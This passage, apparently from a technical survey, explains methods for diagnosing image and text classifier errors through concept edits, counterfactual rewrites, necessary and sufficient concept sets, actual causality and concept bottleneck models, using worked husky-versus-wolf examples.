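Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, an earlier method that uses a network's activations to locate each concept. For each of three network architectures, they took 15,380 images from the Broden dataset, erased the regions each method marked, and measured how much the classifier's confidence fell.

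| Measure | Network | CE-FAM | OCCAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean fall in confidence | ResNet50 | 44.18% | 47.19% |
| Mean fall in confidence | ResNet18 | 49.12% | 51.82% |
| Mean fall in confidence | ViT-B/16 | 46.20% | 49.66% |
| Largest fall per image | ResNet50 | 84.14% | 93.89% |
| Largest fall per image | ResNet18 | 87.78% | 95.93% |
| Largest fall per image | ViT-B/16 | 87.04% | 96.24% |
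| Largest change in log-odds | ResNet50 | 3.37 | 4.57 |
| Largest change in log-odds | ResNet18 | 4.80 | 6.56 |
| Largest change in log-odds | ViT-B/16 | 5.08 | 6.76 |

OCCAM also produced at least one usable concept for 99.6% of images, compared with 82.0% for CE-FAM, and it has the practical advantage of needing no access to the network's internals.

The larger drops in confidence are weaker evidence that OCCAM finds the right causes. A method that always erased the main object would do very well on this test, because a classifier is unlikely to stay confident in the label "parrot" once the parrot is erased. The largest drop per image also tends to grow with the number of concepts a method tries. None of the three measures corrects for the size of the erased region.

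A concept's size in the image affects the explanations too. In one example, a language model summarised OCCAM's results for the class "macaw" as showing that the classifier relied on "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird", "macaw" and "plumage", and much less on the beak and eyes. The first four terms probably all refer to the whole bird, so erasing any of them removes nearly the same pixels, while erasing the beak or eyes removes few. The summary may therefore reflect the size of the erased area more than what the classifier uses.

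Russo and colleagues did divide by area in a later experiment, which ranked concepts for five models that match images with text. Erasing only the weakest of each model's top three concepts cut accuracy from 0.64–0.78 to 0.22–0.29 across the models. This drop would be easier to interpret alongside the drop from erasing random regions of the same size.

On a misclassified image, OCCAM's score measures support for the wrong class. Take the network from section one that gave a husky photograph 0.80 for wolf and 0.12 for husky, and suppose it also has a class for snowfields. Removing the snow changes the two scores to 0.45 and 0.47. Removing the dog leaves an empty snowfield, and the scores might fall to 0.03 and 0.01. OCCAM would give the dog an effect of 0.77 and the snow an effect of 0.35, and name the dog as the main reason for "wolf". This is correct, since the network would not predict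 "wolf" without an animal, but it does not help a developer. Using the husky score instead would put the snow first, because removing the snow raises that score by 0.35, while removing the dog lowers it by 0.11. This is easy to do if the service returns scores for all classes. OCCAM would still miss the absent collar, because it can only delete things from the image.

### Changing a property by degrees

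Image editors that follow written instructions can add or alter a property as well as remove it. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler) uses such an editor to change a property gradually while tracking the classifier's output.

Their editor is a diffusion model, which builds an image by starting from noise and repeatedly predicting what noise to take away. At each step it makes one prediction with the instruction ("make the fur darker") and one without, and combines them:

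combined prediction = prediction without + s × (prediction with − prediction without)

A larger s makes the editor follow the instruction more strongly. Raising s from 1 to 15 turns one photograph of a light-furred dog into a series in which the fur gets steadily darker. The property's score is the average steepness of the classifier's output F over the n images in the series:

E[|∇F|] = (1/n) Σ |∇ₓF(Iₓ)|

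In this formula, Iₓ is the image in which the property has value x, and ∇ₓF is the rate at which the output changes there, estimated from neighbouring images. A score of 0.01 means the output moves by about one percentage point per step. Taking absolute values captures effects that a comparison of the first and last images would miss. In Penzel and Denzler's example, a young person's hair goes from brown to grey to white. An age classifier might raise its estimate at grey and lower it again at white, since some young people dye their hair platinum blonde. The estimates for brown and white hair would then match, even though hair colour had strongly affected the output.

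To test the method, they trained one model on images edited to show dark cats and light dogs, one on images edited to show light cats and dark dogs, and one on the original images. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), reports that the model trained on dark cats and light dogs was right on 93.92% of test images with the same fur colours and on 45.78% of those with the colours swapped.

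They then darkened the fur of a light-furred dog. Both biased models' predictions changed to match the colour. The prediction of the model trained on dark dogs changed from "cat" to "dog", so the edit corrected an error and identified its cause. Darkening the background instead did not change any model's prediction.

The graph of the output is more informative here than the score. On this photograph, fur colour scored 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased models, but also 0.0099 for the unbiased model, which predicted "dog" throughout. The gap was clearer over all the test images of dark cats, where fur colour scored 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased models and 0.0015 for the unbiased one. The score also doesn't show direction, so a developer investigating an error has to check the graph to see whether the change moved the output toward the true class.

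Penzel and Denzler add a significance test, which compares the score with scores from 10,000 random reorderings of the outputs. This tests whether the output changes systematically with the property, so even a tiny effect can be significant. For the model trained on dark cats, the background's effect was significant even though its score was only 0.00006.

They also report that their score beats heat-map methods at predicting whether an edit will change a model's output. For the model trained on dark cats, the score was right 84.27% of the time, compared with 67.70% for the best heat-map method. However, the score is calculated from the model's outputs during that same edit, so this is close to predicting a change after measuring it.

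Penzel and Denzler ran their most convincing tests without a generative editor. Images of harmless moles in a public skin archive often contain colourful patches, which a model can learn to treat as a sign that a mole is harmless. Penzel and Denzler pasted such patches into photographs of melanomas, gradually making them more opaque. For one architecture, the patches scored 0.00531 on a model trained with the bias and 0.00061 on one trained without it, and on average the biased model's prediction changed from melanoma to harmless. Pasting leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged, and the unbiased model serves as a control. In another test, they put toy animals on a turntable and photographed them from every side. The match between the picture and the correct name was strongest in side views and weakest from the front or back. Taking new photographs is slow, but it rules out unintended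 changes by an editor.

### Finding the hypothesis as well as testing it

A developer using this method must already suspect fur colour. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) starts from the classifier's behaviour instead. For many images, it finds a small, realistic change that flips the prediction. A captioning model describes each change in words, and a language model proposes explanations based on patterns in the captions. Finally, an image editor adds each proposed concept to images that lack it and removes it from images that have it, while *GIFT* records how the prediction changes. The initial search needs the classifier's gradients, so only the final check works with query access alone.

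A single edit that changes the prediction often leaves the cause ambiguous. If a red metal ball is recolored brown and the prediction changes, the classifier may be detecting red objects, red metal objects or brown objects. GIFT resolves this by comparing many images, but a developer with one error could instead make further edits to the same photograph, such as changing the original ball from metal to rubber while keeping it red.

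The final check produces two numbers. The first is the share of images in which adding the concept moves the prediction into a class or removing it moves the prediction out. This share estimates the probability that the concept is both necessary and sufficient for the class. The second is the average causal concept effect, which equals the first number minus the share of images in which the prediction moves the opposite way. In a classifier that labels faces "old" or "young", glasses scored 16.0% on the first measure and 11.5% on the second. So glasses made the prediction "old" in 16.0% of images and "young" in another 4.5%, which the average alone would not show.

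The same classifier shows why the check is needed. On a measure of shared information, a receding hairline was more closely associated with the prediction "old" (29.9%) than glasses were (16.5%). But when Zablocki and colleagues edited the images, the hairline scored only 5.0% on the first causal measure, less than a third of the score for glasses.

The researchers also tested GIFT on 12 classifiers trained on computer-generated scenes, each with a hidden rule such as "contains a purple object". GIFT ranked the true rule first for 11 of them. The exception was one of the two classifiers for red metal objects, for which GIFT proposed "red object" and "metal object" separately. When the researchers combined the two by hand, the effect was 61.6%, compared with 42.9% and 11.6% for the separate concepts.

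In a harder test, a classifier decided from a dashboard photograph whether a car could turn right. Its developers had deliberately trained it to answer "no" when there were vehicles on the left. GIFT found this fault, but ranked "dense traffic in left lane" second, with 47%, behind "dense traffic" with 53%. Choosing the concept with the largest effect would have given a plausible explanation that missed the fault. The two concepts overlap, because an editor that adds dense traffic will often put some of it in the left lane. A developer would need to add traffic everywhere except the left lane to tell them apart.

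### Rewriting text

A language model can edit concepts in text. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompt one to change a named concept in a restaurant review and keep the others the same. For example, the model changes "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" to "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter".

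Effects measured on these rewrites differed from effects measured on human-written edits by an average of 0.28 to 0.32. Averaging over ten rewrites instead of one reduced this error to between 0.24 and 0.29. This takes little extra work and should also help with image editors, because one odd edit then affects the result less. Searching existing reviews for a similar one with better service is up to 1,000 times faster than generating rewrites, but the best such method had an error of 0.52.

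Gat and colleagues also prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals rank concepts in the order of their true average effects. A diagnosis that blames the concept with the largest effect needs this ranking to be correct. The proof assumes that the rewritten texts give the same expected prediction as true counterfactuals, so it does not cover a rewriter with a systematic bias. It also does not guarantee the ranking for a single review, because it concerns averages.

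Language models do have such biases. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o corrected spelling mistakes even when told to change nothing but the requested property. They added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel, then measured how the first letter affected the score from a reward model, which rates the quality of a text. One misspelled review beginning "It wsa great" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Someone comparing only these two scores would conclude that starting with a vowel lowered the review's score by 2.0 points.

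The solution is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that started with a vowel, which also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, because both have correct spelling. Across the dataset, as the researchers added more typos, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero, while the estimate from single rewriting became less accurate. Making both rewrites of 25,000 reviews cost about $60.

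Double rewriting works on average if the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the change and their effect on the score is additive, with no interaction with the concept. It is less suited to explaining a single error. In the example, both rewrites remove the typos that caused the low score, so the method correctly clears the first letter but does not identify the real cause. A developer should therefore also compare the original with the twice-rewritten version, since any difference between their scores comes from something the rewriter changed by accident.

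Another approach is to check each rewrite before using it. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly classifies "a bright orange, mushy papaya" as not tasty. The paper changes "mushy" to "firm" and then checks that the colour is still the same. This can only catch changes to concepts on the list of those being checked, which probably would not include spelling.

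Small side effects of an edit are tolerable when the concept's own effect is large. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to find irrelevant features that sway language models acting as judges, proves that the error in the features it recovers is at most twice the size of the rewriting errors divided by the strength of the intended signal. By the same reasoning, a slightly careless edit can still reveal a concept that moves a prediction by 0.60, but the order of two concepts with effects of 0.05 and 0.04 may depend entirely on the editor used.

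### What else changes in the picture

Image editors can have side effects that are hard to see. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) studied inpainting models that compress and reconstruct the whole image, which leaves faint traces even outside the erased region. One detector of edited images was about 95% accurate when it saw only the background, but its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers restored the original background. An ordinary classifier isn't trained to find such traces and may ignore them, but the experiment shows that a network can respond to parts of a picture that look untouched. For local edits, pasting back the original pixels outside the edited region is an easy precaution.

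Russo and colleagues address this problem by comparing the overall statistics of the original and edited images. The Fréchet Inception Distance between the two sets, which is zero when their statistics match, was 0.76 on Broden and 1.20 on a second dataset. The researchers conclude that removing the concepts caused the falls in confidence. The low values suggest that the edited images look natural as a group, but they do not show how the classifier responds to a filled patch in a particular photograph. A more direct control is to erase and refill a region of the same size that does not contain the concept.

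Repeating the measurement with a different editor also helps. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removed objects from scenes to compare which ones mattered to people and to models that describe images. It repeated the analysis with a second inpainting model because the main one might have filled the gaps in a characteristic way or altered other parts of the scene. The differences between people and models remained. Agreement between editors is good evidence that a result doesn't come from a quirk of either one, though both may make the same mistake.

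Large regions cause a different problem. Russo and colleagues excluded only masks covering at least 99% of an image, so a concept could cover 90% and still count. If snow fills most of the husky photograph, removing it means inventing most of a new one, and the classifier may also lose confidence simply because so little of the original is left. Replacing the snow with several different surfaces would show how much the result depends on the replacement.

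An edit can also leave part of the concept behind. *GeoRemover* (2025) notes that removing an object often leaves its shadow or reflection, so it first removes the object from the scene's geometry to make these disappear too. *Corner Cases* (2025) widened its masks before erasing objects to avoid visible edges, but the backgrounds still held cues to the label. If removing an object barely changes the prediction, the classifier may not depend on the object, or it may still recognise the object from what remains.

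*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) removed seals from 44 wildlife photographs in which a detector had found them, and the detector then found nothing in 36 of them. Replacing the seal with a boat was harder, and only 20 of the 44 results looked plausible. In some images, removing one seal also raised the detector's confidence in another, so even a clean removal can change a model's predictions for the rest of the scene.

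### When other concepts should change too

Not every accompanying change is a fault in the edit. Snow reflects light, so a photograph of the same husky without snow would also have less glare. Suppose the husky model uses both:

log-odds of husky = 1.0 × pointed ears − 1.5 × snow − 1.5 × glare

With all three present, the log-odds of "husky" are −2.0 and the prediction is "wolf". Removing the snow but keeping the glare raises them to −0.5, a probability of 0.38, and the prediction is still "wolf". Removing the glare as well raises them to 1.0, a probability of 0.73, and the prediction becomes "husky". Whether the snow explains the error therefore depends on which edited image is used as the counterfactual.

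*From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, technical report, May 2025) uses causal relationships in the world to decide what else should change when a concept is edited. Smiling raises the cheekbones, so a counterfactual in which a person does not smile should let the cheekbones change. The paper calls such a concept a descendant of the one that was edited. Concepts that are not descendants, such as the person's gender, should stay the same even if they are correlated with smiling in the dataset. The same rule would let the glare change with the snow but keep the trees that appear in most snowy photographs.

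Even if we know that removing a smile can change a person's cheekbones, we may not know how it would change them in a given face. In a simplified version of the report's example, 60% of smiling faces and 30% of unsmiling faces have high cheekbones. One photograph shows a smiling person with high cheekbones. If a person's cheekbones when smiling are unrelated to how they look at rest, there is a 30% chance that this person's would still be high without the smile. If instead everyone with high cheekbones at rest also has them when smiling, the chance is 50%, because half of the 60% who have high cheekbones when smiling keep them at rest. Both possibilities predict the same dataset, so no number of ordinary photographs could show which is correct.

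Hwang and colleagues prove that this problem affects every counterfactual question of this type about a classifier that works directly on images, when the only evidence is ordinary data and the classifier's predictions on it. Running the classifier on an edited image gives an answer, but the edit depends on the missing assumption about the cheekbones. Two good editors may build in different assumptions and so give different effects for the same concept.

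Their solution is to build models that use only the concept in question and concepts that are not its descendants. They tested this on images of coloured digits, some with a bar at the top, where the digit influenced whether the bar appeared. The model that used digit, colour and bar was the most accurate, but its estimated response to a change of digit was badly wrong. The model that used only digit and colour was less accurate but gave correct estimates. This method does not help someone diagnose an existing image classifier, but it does show that edits need care when the concept has descendants. Changing the colour caused no trouble for any of the models because colour had no descendants.

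Some editing methods now state their assumptions about how concepts influence each other. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) gives a model a list of the concepts in a picture and their influences on each other, prompts it to identify which other concepts an edit would change, and edits those too while preserving the rest. For synthetic texts, Toker and colleagues pass each change through a causal model they wrote, so the consequences are known. With real faces, Bjøru and colleagues found that making a person older also makes grey hair and glasses more likely, so many different images count as the older version. The effects they calculated varied with the type of probability model they used.

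The right edit depends on the developer's purpose. Letting descendants respond gives the total effect, which estimates how the classifier would have treated a real photograph taken without snow. Holding them fixed gives the direct effect, which shows whether the classifier responds to the snow itself. In their prompts, Gat and colleagues always hold fixed any concept that influences both the edited concept and the outcome, and they hold descendants fixed only when they want the direct effect. In the husky example, making both edits would show that snow and glare each contribute 1.5 to the log-odds. A developer who measured only the total effect might collect photographs of huskies on overcast snow, which would not train the model to stop treating glare as a sign of a wolf.

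## Errors that no single concept explains

Ranking concepts by their separate effects works only if changing at least one concept alone changes the output. Suppose a model's log-odds of "husky" are 2 when a photograph shows neither snow nor forest, and −2 when it shows either or both. The model labels a husky in a snowy forest as a wolf. Removing only the snow or only the forest leaves the log-odds at −2, but removing both raises them to 2.

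| Change | Log-odds of husky | Probability of husky | Effect on probability | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −2 | 0.12 | – | wolf |
| Remove the snow | −2 | 0.12 | 0 | wolf |
| Remove the forest | −2 | 0.12 | 0 | wolf |
| Remove both | 2 | 0.88 | +0.76 | husky |

Snow and forest each have zero effect separately, although together they account for the whole error. If adding a collar raised the probability by 0.01, someone using the "largest effect" rule would conclude that the missing collar was the cause.

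An outcome like this is overdetermined, which means it has several causes that would each have been enough alone. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time reveals no cause. In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Researchers have found preemption inside language models, where some components take over when an experimenter disables others.

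Mueller recommends inserting possible causes as well as removing them. When the husky photograph has neither snow nor forest, putting either one back lowers the probability of "husky" from 0.88 to 0.12. Testing eight concepts both ways takes 18 queries: the original photograph, eight versions with one concept removed, one with all eight removed, and eight with only one concept restored.

It is unclear how often the problem arises in practice. Mueller notes that causes in a network usually add up, so that each has a measurable effect, and that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. But a label can be overdetermined even when the score behind it is not. Suppose negative log-odds give the label "wolf", and snow and forest each subtract 3 from log-odds that would otherwise be 2. With both present, the log-odds are −4, and removing either one raises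 them only to −1, so the label stays the same. A developer who checks only whether the label changes will miss both concepts, but recording the log-odds would show that each has an effect of 3.

### Necessary and sufficient sets

A set of concepts is sufficient for a prediction if keeping the set preserves the prediction, whatever happens to the other concepts. It is necessary if erasing the set changes the prediction. In the snowy forest example, snow and forest are each sufficient for "wolf", so the prediction changes only if both are erased. The pair is therefore necessary, but neither concept is necessary alone.

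Canizales and colleagues search for minimal sufficient sets, which they call abductive explanations, and minimal necessary sets, which they call contrastive explanations. A set is minimal if no concept can be dropped from it. Suppose another model predicts "wolf" when a dog has a grey coat and there is snow or forest in the picture. For a grey husky in a snowy forest, the abductive explanations are {coat, snow} and {coat, forest}, and the contrastive explanations are {coat} and {snow, forest}.

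Each abductive set here shares a concept with each contrastive set, as is always the case. If the two had no concept in common, we could erase the contrastive set and leave the abductive one intact, and the prediction would have to both change and stay the same. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) showed that, for classifiers written as logical formulas, the abductive sets are exactly the minimal sets that share a member with every contrastive set, and vice versa. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that, as a result, a feature belongs to some abductive set if and only if it belongs to some contrastive one. A developer who only wants to know which concepts play any part in an error can therefore look for contrastive sets, which take fewer checks to compute.

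### Erasing concepts named by words

As in CounTEX, the concept vectors come from text and the edit takes place in CLIP's space. For each word, Canizales and colleagues average the vectors CLIP produces for dozens of captions such as "a photo of a taxi". One linear map takes the model's activations into CLIP's space, where an erasure procedure sets the strength of the chosen concepts to zero. A second linear map takes the edited activations back to the model's own space, and the rest of the model classifies them.

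A concept's strength is its cosine similarity with the image, so it can be negative. Erasing a concept with negative strength raises that strength to zero, so the method can detect some cases where the absence of something caused the prediction. For example, one model's correct "car" predictions often depended on a negative strength for "flight".

They compare three erasure procedures. Their own, Ortho, makes the smallest change that sets the scores of the erased concepts to zero and leaves all other scores unchanged. It can therefore erase grass without removing green, although the two vectors overlap. The edit is 1.15 times as large as simply subtracting grass if the vectors' cosine similarity is 0.5, and 2.3 times as large if it is 0.9.

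LEACE uses labelled images to compute a transformation after which no linear classifier can detect the concept. SpLiCE rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concept vectors and leaves out the ones to be erased. With VGG19, an older image network, the rewriting alone often changed the prediction, so Canizales and colleagues dropped SpLiCE for that network.

Erasing a concept in CLIP's space may not remove it from the model's own activations. The researchers trained a separate wheel detector on a model's activations, and it gave an average strength of 0.92 on images with wheels. After they erased "wheels" in CLIP's space and mapped the result back, the detector still gave 0.79. Erasing "ears", which these images did not show, gave 0.84. The researchers treat such results as passing their checks because erasure lowered the strength, but the activations evidently kept most of the information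 the detector used to identify wheels.

### Searching without trying every combination

A vocabulary of 300 concepts has 2³⁰⁰ subsets, and checking even one takes a lot of computation. Showing that ten concepts are sufficient would require testing all of the roughly 2 × 10⁸⁷ combinations of the other 290.

Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the model is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never changes the original prediction to a different one. Under this assumption, if the prediction stays the same when all 290 other concepts are erased, it also stays the same when only some of them are, so a single forward pass is enough to check every combination.

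They use three search algorithms:

- NaiveEnum tries single concepts, then pairs, and stops there. For 300 concepts that is at most 45,150 sets.
- XpEnum uses the relationship between the two kinds of set. It proposes a set that shares a concept with every contrastive set found so far, erases everything else and checks the label.
- XpSatEnum takes the sets found for each image in a group and tests them on the group's other images.

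For the grey husky, XpEnum would first propose the empty set. Erasing all three concepts changes the label, so the three together are necessary, and dropping the unneeded ones might leave {snow, forest}. The next proposal must include snow or forest. Keeping only the snow, with the coat and the forest erased, also changes the label, and shrinking the erased pair leaves {coat}. The proposals {coat, snow} and {coat, forest} then both preserve "wolf", and no others remain. With Ortho, XpEnum took five to ten minutes for a group of 700 images, while XpSatEnum averaged five hours.

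The monotonicity assumption is especially doubtful for errors, because a misclassified photograph usually contains some evidence for its true class. Suppose snow and forest each contribute −1 to the log-odds of "husky" and pointed ears contribute 1.5. With all three, the log-odds are −0.5 and the label is "wolf". Keeping only the snow gives −1, so snow would pass the one-pass check for sufficiency. But restoring the ears raises the log-odds to 0.5, and the label becomes "husky".

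Adding pixels can cause a similar reversal. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, found that a network classified a photograph as a ladybug and gave the same label to a small set of the photograph's pixels. When they added a few more pixels from the photograph to that set, the network predicted a young newt.

Canizales and colleagues tested the assumption on the most widely shared abductive sets. They restored ten random concepts one at a time and checked whether the prediction held. In five groups of correctly classified images, it held in 71% to 99% of checks. In the three misclassified groups with enough images, it held in 99% of checks for lakes labelled as pasture, 65% for misclassified trucks and 53% for rivers labelled as annual crops. They conclude that the assumption holds in most cases near the sets they tested,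 although for the rivers the prediction changed in almost half the checks.

Canizales and colleagues prove that the one-pass definition gives the right contrastive sets even without monotonicity. If erasing part of a set already changes the prediction, that part is itself a smaller necessary set, so a minimal set must be one that changes the prediction when erased completely. Their shrinking step can still miss a smaller set because it tries dropping only one concept at a time. If erasing three concepts changes the label, and erasing just one of them, the snow, also changes it, but erasing any two does not, the procedure will stop at three and miss the single concept.

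Ortho may allow a method that takes much less computation. Its formula subtracts a separate amount for each erased concept. If only linear steps follow, as when the edit comes just before a network's last layer, each class score also changes by a separate amount per concept. A developer could then measure how erasing each of the 300 concepts alone changes the scores, and add those changes to predict the result of erasing any set. In that case, a set changes the label when its summed effects are large enough, so the sets cannot reveal an either-or rule like the one for snow and forest.

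### Sets found for misclassified images

Canizales and colleagues applied the method to CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19, using photographs of animals and vehicles and satellite images of land. They grouped images by true and predicted class and counted how often each set explained an image in the group. For three groups of errors, these were the single concepts whose erasure most often changed the wrong label:

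| Error | Network | Ortho | LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck given another label | ResNet18 | taxi 55%, whip 48% | Civic 75%, taxi 70%, van 65% |
| Deer labelled "car" | VGG19 | wild, lion, pasture, extinct (80% each) | traffic, parking, van, bus (100% each) |
| Lake labelled "pasture" | VGG19 | sea 100%, ocean 99%, fog 98%, mosquito 97% | smoke, comet, dust, ocean, sea (100% each) |

The truck results make sense, since removing evidence for a car or van should make a network less likely to mistake a truck for one. The deer results contradict each other. LEACE identifies traffic and parking, which a developer might read as a background problem, while Ortho identifies wildlife and pasture, which ought to support "deer". The deer percentages are all multiples of 20, which suggests the group contains only about five images.

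The lake results are even stranger, because erasing "sea" should not make a network less likely to mistake a lake for a pasture. Erasing "mosquito" or "comet" works nearly as well, so probably either these predictions change under almost any perturbation or the words do not describe the directions being erased. Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that the maps between VGG19 and CLIP were less accurate than the others.

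An illustration in the paper presents concept-level "repairs" for misclassified images, but a contrastive set guarantees only that the prediction changes, not that it becomes correct. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, a network mislabelled a photograph as an ox, and masking the pixels responsible changed the label to "moped". *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) notes that the definition is simple to adapt to require a particular class, which for an error should be the true one. Canizales and colleagues do not report how often the prediction for a misclassified image changed to the true class.

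Their test on edited photographs is the strongest reason for caution. They took correctly classified images, found contrastive sets such as {sea, freight} for ships, and had an image editor remove both concepts from each one. According to the sets, the labels should have changed, but 96% of the edited images kept their class. The removed concepts were still positively present in the activations, and the researchers conclude that networks infer concepts from context. That may be right, since a ship suggests the sea even on a white background. Another possible explanation is that erasing "sea" from the activations also removes part of what makes the object look like a ship. Either way, a developer who took {sea, freight} to mean that removing the sea and freight from a photograph would change its label would usually have been wrong.

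### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Canizales and colleagues' definitions closely resemble those in the theory of actual causality, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed to define when one particular event caused another. Kelly and Chockler use a later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, which has three conditions. The cause and the effect must both have happened. Changing the cause must prevent the effect, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values. No smaller part of the cause may satisfy the first two conditions.

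Holding other variables fixed deals with preemption. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we keep that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw was a cause. When both rocks hit at once, the cause is the pair of throws, and by convention Halpern counts each part of a cause as a cause too. Likewise, snow and forest are jointly the cause of "wolf", and each is a cause as part of the pair. Kelly and Chockler prove that contrastive explanations and actual causes are the same for a classifier whose inputs can vary independently.

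The theory also grades causes. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, defines a contingency set as other changes that do not alter the output themselves but after which changing the cause does. The cause's responsibility is then

responsibility = 1 / (1 + size of the smallest contingency set)

In the snowy forest, removing the forest is a contingency for the snow, and vice versa, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. Both concepts get credit even though their separate effects are zero. For the grey husky, the coat has a responsibility of 1 because erasing it alone changes the label, and snow and forest again have 1/2 each. However, the measure counts changes but ignores their size. A concept whose removal takes "husky" from 0.49 to 0.51 scores 1, the same as one whose removal takes it from 0.01 to 0.99.

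Bertossi connects responsibility with consistency-based diagnosis, an older method for finding broken parts in a machine. In his example, an AND gate feeds an OR gate. The AND gate receives 1 and 0, so it should output 0. The OR gate receives the AND gate's output and a 1, so it should output 1, but the circuit outputs 0. This contradicts the assumption that both gates work. The AND gate can't be the only broken part, because the OR gate's other input should still make it output 1. Assuming that the OR gate is broken removes the contradiction, so {OR gate} is the minimal diagnosis.

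Bertossi shows that, for models that describe only how working parts behave, a part is an actual cause exactly when it belongs to some minimal diagnosis. The other parts in that diagnosis form its contingency set. A part's responsibility is therefore one divided by the number of parts in the smallest minimal diagnosis that includes it. Methods for finding diagnoses can also find causes.

To apply this to a classifier, Bertossi assumes that the classifier works and treats the input values as the parts that might be abnormal. The diagnosis is then a set of inputs to change. But when a neural network misclassifies a photograph of a husky, the photograph is fine and the fault is in the network. To find the broken part the way one finds a broken gate in a circuit, developers would need a description of what each part should do, which they do not normally have.

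### Choosing among the sets

Sets of concepts can describe joint causes that a ranking misses, but there may be very many sets. For the lakes labelled as pasture, XpSatEnum with Ortho found an average of 10,234 abductive sets per image. Exact searches also do not scale. Kelly and Chockler prove that the decision problems behind such explanations are co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves them quickly in every case.

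Canizales and colleagues reduce the number of explanations by keeping sets of concepts that explain many images. In most groups, ten or fewer sets were enough to cover every image, and sets of one or two concepts usually covered more images than larger ones. This makes the output readable, but it does less to show that the chosen sets are the real causes, because a few sets can easily cover images that each have thousands of valid explanations. For example, {smoke, rat, duck} was among the five most common sets for lakes that CLIP labelled as forest.

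Ranking sets by size or responsibility can also favour an unhelpful set. Both rankings put {coat} ahead of {snow, forest} for the grey husky, although the coat is part of the dog and the snow and forest are only background. Bertossi's framework lets an analyst rule out changes to some variables, depending on the application. Ruling out changes to the animal would leave {snow, forest} as the only contrastive set. The developer has to make this judgement, because neither the model nor the search can determine which properties ought to matter.

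Erasing every concept at once before searching also helps. If the prediction stays the same, the vocabulary probably lacks the cause, a problem that Abid and colleagues' search does not detect. Canizales and colleagues used this test to choose their vocabularies. If the prediction changes, that is weaker evidence that the vocabulary contains the cause when the list is long, because erasing 300 independent directions from a 512-dimensional space destroys most of the information about the image.

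A developer who has a short list of concepts and edits the photograph itself can test every pair. For eight concepts, this adds 28 queries to the 18 for single removals and restorations. The extra queries are worthwhile in cases like the grey husky, where restoring the snow to a picture without the coat would not change the label, but removing the snow and forest together would correct it.

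## Correcting concepts in models that predict through them

All the methods so far have to find a concept inside a trained network or edit it in the input, and it is often unclear whether the edit changed the intended concept. A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem by predicting a list of named concepts from the input and then computing the label from those predictions alone, so changing a concept means overwriting one number.

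In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built models that predict through concepts by giving one layer of an ordinary network one unit per concept and training each unit to match human labels. Their knee model predicted ten features of an X-ray, such as bone spurs, and used them to grade arthritis. Their bird model predicted 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and used them to choose among 200 species. The knee model was slightly more accurate than a standard network, but the best bird model misclassified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. Bird models that learned concepts separately from species got 3.4% of concepts wrong, while linear separators fitted to a standard network's activations, like those behind concept vectors, got 9.3% wrong.

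To diagnose an error, someone who can see the input replaces a predicted concept with its true value, recomputes the label and checks whether the error disappears. Correcting two concepts reduced the knee model's typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

### Misread concepts and wrong weights

The husky formula from section one can serve as the second half of a bottleneck model:

log-odds of husky = 1.0 × pointed ears − 3.0 × snow + 1.5 × collar

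The model now predicts a probability for each of the three concepts from the photograph. Suppose the photograph shows a husky with pointed ears and no collar standing on pale sand, and the model predicts 0.9 for ears, 0.8 for snow and 0.2 for collar.

| Correction | Log-odds of husky | Probability of husky | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −1.2 | 0.23 | wolf |
| Pointed ears, 0.9 to 1 | −1.1 | 0.25 | wolf |
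| Snow, 0.8 to 0 | 1.2 | 0.77 | husky |
| Collar, 0.2 to 0 | −1.5 | 0.18 | wolf |
| All three | 1.0 | 0.73 | husky |

The model mistook sand for snow, and correcting that concept fixes the label. Setting the collar concept to its true value makes the prediction worse, because the model had weakly detected a collar that wasn't there, and that false detection was evidence for the right label.

If the model predicts all three concepts perfectly for the original husky in real snow but still labels it "wolf", there is no concept to correct. The fault is the weight on snow. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) makes the same distinction between errors in the concepts and errors in the step from concepts to label. The two kinds of error need different repairs. Photographs of pale sand would help the model recognise snow, but they would not stop it from treating snow as a sign of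 a wolf. To fix that, developers could add photographs of huskies in snow, or remove the snow concept and retrain.

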